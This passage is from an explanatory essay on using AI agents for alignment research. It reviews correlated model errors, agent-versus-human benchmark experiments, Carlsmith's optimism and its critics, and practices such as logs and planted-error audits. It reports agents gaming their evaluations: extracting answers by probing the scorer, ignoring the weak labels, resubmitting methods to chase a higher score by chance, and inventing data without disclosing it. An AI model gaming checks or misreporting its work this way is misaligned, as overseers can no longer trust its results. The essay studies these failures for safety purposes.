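Using different assumptions also helps. If five studies rely on one assumption and five on another, and each assumption independently has a 10% chance of being false, ten "safe" results leave only a 1.1% chance that the model is unsafe. A team with money for more research should therefore test the assumption, or find a method that doesn't need it, before ordering an eleventh study of the same kind.

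This only works if someone notices the assumption. An assessor who misses it will report 0.002%, and a reviewer who checks the ten papers one at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them. The error comes from combining the papers, and it can easily happen that no one is responsible for that step.

### Are AI errors harder to spot than human ones?

Human alignment researchers also make mistakes, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect AI mistakes to be harder for people to catch. The evidence for these reasons varies a lot.

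The best-supported reason is optimisation pressure. Training on human approval tends to leave in the mistakes that people miss, as the earlier experiments with small models suggest. *IdeaTaste* (2026) found that in blind review, AI research proposals scored 20 points below human papers on expected success but only 4 points below on presentation. Training on approval may not be the cause of this gap, and human researchers also learn to write what reviewers like. But anyone who judges a proposal by how well it reads would miss most of the difference in expected success.

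Agents may also make "alien" mistakes that no person would make. In one example, an agent saves a test for scheming as scheming_test.py. The model being tested could infer from the file name that it is being tested, but a reviewer who reads only the finished paper wouldn't see the name. Strange mistakes aren't always harder to spot than familiar ones, though, and some are obvious to anyone who looks in the right place.

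There is good evidence that different models make the same errors, which is the third reason. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, whereas 0.1 to 0.3 is typical for human forecasters. Averaging three equally good forecasts with a correlation of 0.77 reduces the error only as much as averaging

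3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.2

independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.2, three forecasts would be worth about 2.1. The human range comes from separate research, so the comparison is rough. Forecasting is also not the same as designing experiments, and human alignment researchers, who read the same papers and often know one another, may share more errors than a crowd of forecasters.

The fourth reason is that agents can produce research much faster than people can check it, and grading AI proofs already strained First Proof's referees. This leaves less time to look for each mistake, though it doesn't make any single mistake harder to see. Leike suggests having models replicate the most interesting results many times. That would expose lucky results, but not a false assumption shared by every replication.

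Finally, future agents may rely on arguments that people can't follow, though today's research gives little evidence for this. Leike says that people can still read and understand what models produce, and he expects this to remain true of an automated researcher with human-level ability. He agrees that oversight will become much harder once people can no longer understand the output.

### Automated researchers against preset tests

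AI agents do very well when people have decided in advance how to measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents to work on ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and leaking private information.

For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, trying to improve a small model. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method and write a short paper about it before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks, whose questions the agents never saw. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

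(new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score).

A model that went from 60% to 80% had closed half of the gap to 100%. The overall score was the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, so it fell to zero if any benchmark failed to improve. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. Another benchmark, which the agents didn't know about, tested whether the improvement carried over. The top method for each of the ten failures beat the untrained model on this benchmark.

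For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

The contest was unequal because the human researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas, whereas the agents' winning method was the best of about 150 scored attempts. Part of its lead was therefore probably luck. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both preserved the model's abilities and scored above zero, which may reflect the difficulty of getting a method right first time more than the researchers' ability. Chen and colleagues accept that the comparison isn't direct, and conclude that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine.

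A smaller trial came closer to the plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The audit covered only the ten failures, so the scores don't show that the model was nearly as safe overall as the released version.

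Preset tests also make it easier to tell who is responsible for an error. Suppose a company uses one of these methods to reduce deception, and its model still deceives customers. If the agent cheated, its code and logs may show how. If the method passed fairly, the tests missed the kind of deception that mattered, and the people who chose them have to explain why. The agent couldn't have changed its account of the method to fit the results, because the system froze the paper beforehand. In open-ended research, one agent might choose the question, the measure and the interpretation, so an investigator would find it much harder to tell a bad method from a bad test.

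One weakness in the safeguards was that the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, did the research, approved the code and reviewed suspected cheating. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), and none of the methods they reported came from those attempts. In most cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. The true number may be higher, because a model that overlooks a problem in its own work may overlook it again as a reviewer.

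The agents also tended to converge on the same approach. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an idea that builds on one earlier paper. If that approach has a hidden flaw, nearly all of those methods share it.

### Cheating in the weak-to-strong experiment

An earlier Anthropic experiment shows what people can find when they inspect this kind of work. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents a problem that stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A stronger model has to learn a task from training examples that a weak model has labeled, often wrongly.

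The score measures how much of the performance gap the strong model recovers. If the weak model gets 60% of answers right and the strong one would get 80% after training on correct labels, then a strong model that reaches 75% using the weak labels scores

(75 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60) = 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods for judging which of two chatbot replies is better, and their best score was 0.23. The agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 after another five days and cost about $18,000.

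The researchers also found several kinds of cheating that none of them had predicted. On the maths task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak model's labels and chose that answer. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others changed one answer at a time and watched the score to learn which answer was correct. When the researchers closed one loophole, the agents found new ones. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the team detected and disqualified these entries.

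This supports the claim that AI mistakes can be alien, since experts who knew the problem well didn't anticipate them. It gives less support to the claim that people can't spot them, because these people did, though nobody knows how many they missed. The researchers also bear some responsibility, because they allowed unlimited submissions to their scoring service, which made it possible to extract the answers. But they found that a limit prevented this only when it was very strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours.

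Wen and colleagues could still understand the agents' ideas, and checking them took far less time than coming up with them would have. The best method also worked on new data, scoring 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. But when they tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, it brought no significant improvement. They suspect they applied it badly. Either way, a method can do extremely well on a preset test and still not work in the setting the test was meant to represent.

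### The optimists' case, and the replies

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful than Bowkis and colleagues. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. In some fields, people only have to check whether a number goes up. In ordinary science, experiments and mathematics expose many mistakes. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, people can only think and argue, and they have a poor record of reaching agreement. Carlsmith groups much of alignment research with ordinary science and thinks people can evaluate it about as well as biology or physics.

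He also points out that the first automated researchers only need to match the best human experts, so judging their work should be much easier than judging a superintelligence's. Companies want AI to do reliable research in many fields, which gives them a strong commercial reason to solve the general problem of checking its work. Once agents can do experimental alignment research well, they can run huge numbers of experiments on ways to check conceptual alignment research.

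Leike adds that researchers can now measure progress in several areas of alignment, so agents could work on those areas without first mastering fuzzy judgment. But he admits that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, despite working on them for much of the year.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, one commenter objects that ordinary science depends on conceptual judgment too. The commenter describes finding two very different figures for how quickly the brain reabsorbs certain chemicals, about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. Repeating the experiments would confirm both figures. The commenter explains the difference by saying that one of the experiments wasn't measuring reabsorption.

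Carlsmith answers that scientists could test this explanation once somebody suggested it. The commenter replies that this only helps with problems the AI mentions. If the AI says that a paper has left out nothing important, nobody can easily verify that. This is a serious difficulty because human editors and AI reviewers both seem most likely to miss omissions. Researchers could at least remove something important from papers and see how often the AI still approves them.

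Another objection is that a company can recover from a failed attempt to make its models more capable, but perhaps not from releasing a dangerous one. Carlsmith largely agrees. He thinks it very possible that research on AI capabilities is inherently easier to automate than alignment research, and he supports restraint in developing more capable systems.

A commenter on Leike's essay points out that even a crisp task such as writing code involves dozens of small judgments about what to plot or which pattern to mention, so people can't pick out the fuzzy parts and check only those. But most of these choices don't affect the conclusion. If people still read the important results, they can correct a recurring mistake if they notice it.

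The two sides are closest on the final safety assessment. Carlsmith says it is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one accurate estimate of risk. He is cautiously optimistic that people can do most of the conceptual work needed to build the first trustworthy automated researcher. Bowkis and colleagues are more worried about later rounds, when agents assemble the assessments themselves. They want developers to train agents to make these judgments, either by starting with easier tasks or by breaking a hard judgment into parts that people can check. But existing methods for breaking judgments into parts, such as having two AIs debate a question, have no good way to recombine the parts when their uncertainties are correlated. People should therefore keep combining the evidence themselves for now.

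### Five working practices

Teams that use AI for alignment research can already do several things to catch mistakes and make clear who is responsible for them. Some of these practices are supported by much better evidence than others.

| Practice | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Save complete logs | Good for finding hidden faults, thin for replaying whole projects |
| Audit reviewers with planted errors | Good for comparing reviewers, weaker for predicting what they miss in real work |
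| Use reviewers from different model families | Mixed |
| Name an owner for each key judgment | Weak, and mostly from individual cases |
| Require authors to defend the argument unaided | Weak, though the reasoning is sound |

Logs matter because a finished paper may not show the decision that made it wrong. Luo and colleagues found that two automated research systems sometimes invented data or used only part of the data they were given, without mentioning it in the paper. A reader can't discover this from the paper, and their AI auditor did much better with logs and code than with papers alone. Logs also make replay tests possible, and these are much easier to run with agents than with editors. Chen and colleagues paid $4 an hour per agent, so repeating a full 48-hour run with five agents would cost about $960 in model fees, plus computing costs. The team should keep the logs where the agents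 can't alter them.

Planted errors show how far to trust a review that finds no mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues propose that one team have an agent hide mistakes in a collection of papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. About 100 planted errors would be enough to measure the share that reviewers catch to within 10 percentage points. Some should be false assumptions spread across several papers, because errors confined to single papers can't test whether reviewers would notice the problem in the ten-study example. Real mistakes from past projects are also useful, because planted ones can be easier to find.

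Using models from different families has had disappointing results. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine AI judges from seven families, and the panel did no better than its best member. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) also found that family wasn't a consistent source of variety, although two judges trained from the same base model had more closely correlated errors (0.36 to 0.39) than different models did on average (0.24). *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of over 350 models in which, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

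A better approach is to choose reviewers that miss different things. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a reviewer from another model family shared no fewer errors than one from the same family. But replacing a judge with the system whose errors were least like the judge's improved results by 10 points, compared with only 3 for the system whose errors were most like them. That pattern comes from just six set-ups. A planted-error audit would let a team measure how often its own reviewers, including the human ones, miss the same errors.

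Naming an owner makes a particular person answerable for each judgment the assessment depends on. One person might have to defend the claim that an honesty test predicts behaviour after release, and another might have to defend the estimate of how likely a shared assumption is to be false. Named owners might have prevented the unchecked citations in *Lacey*, but we can't tell from one case how many errors they would prevent. An owner also needs enough time to examine the judgment and the authority to delay a release. Otherwise she becomes a moral crumple zone, blamed for errors she had little power to prevent.

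Before the release, each owner should answer questions from someone outside the project without a model's help. A good question about the ten studies is, "What would these results look like if the model were unsafe and your main assumption were false?" An owner who understands the argument will see that the results would look much the same, while one who has only read the model's summary may answer that ten studies can't all be wrong.
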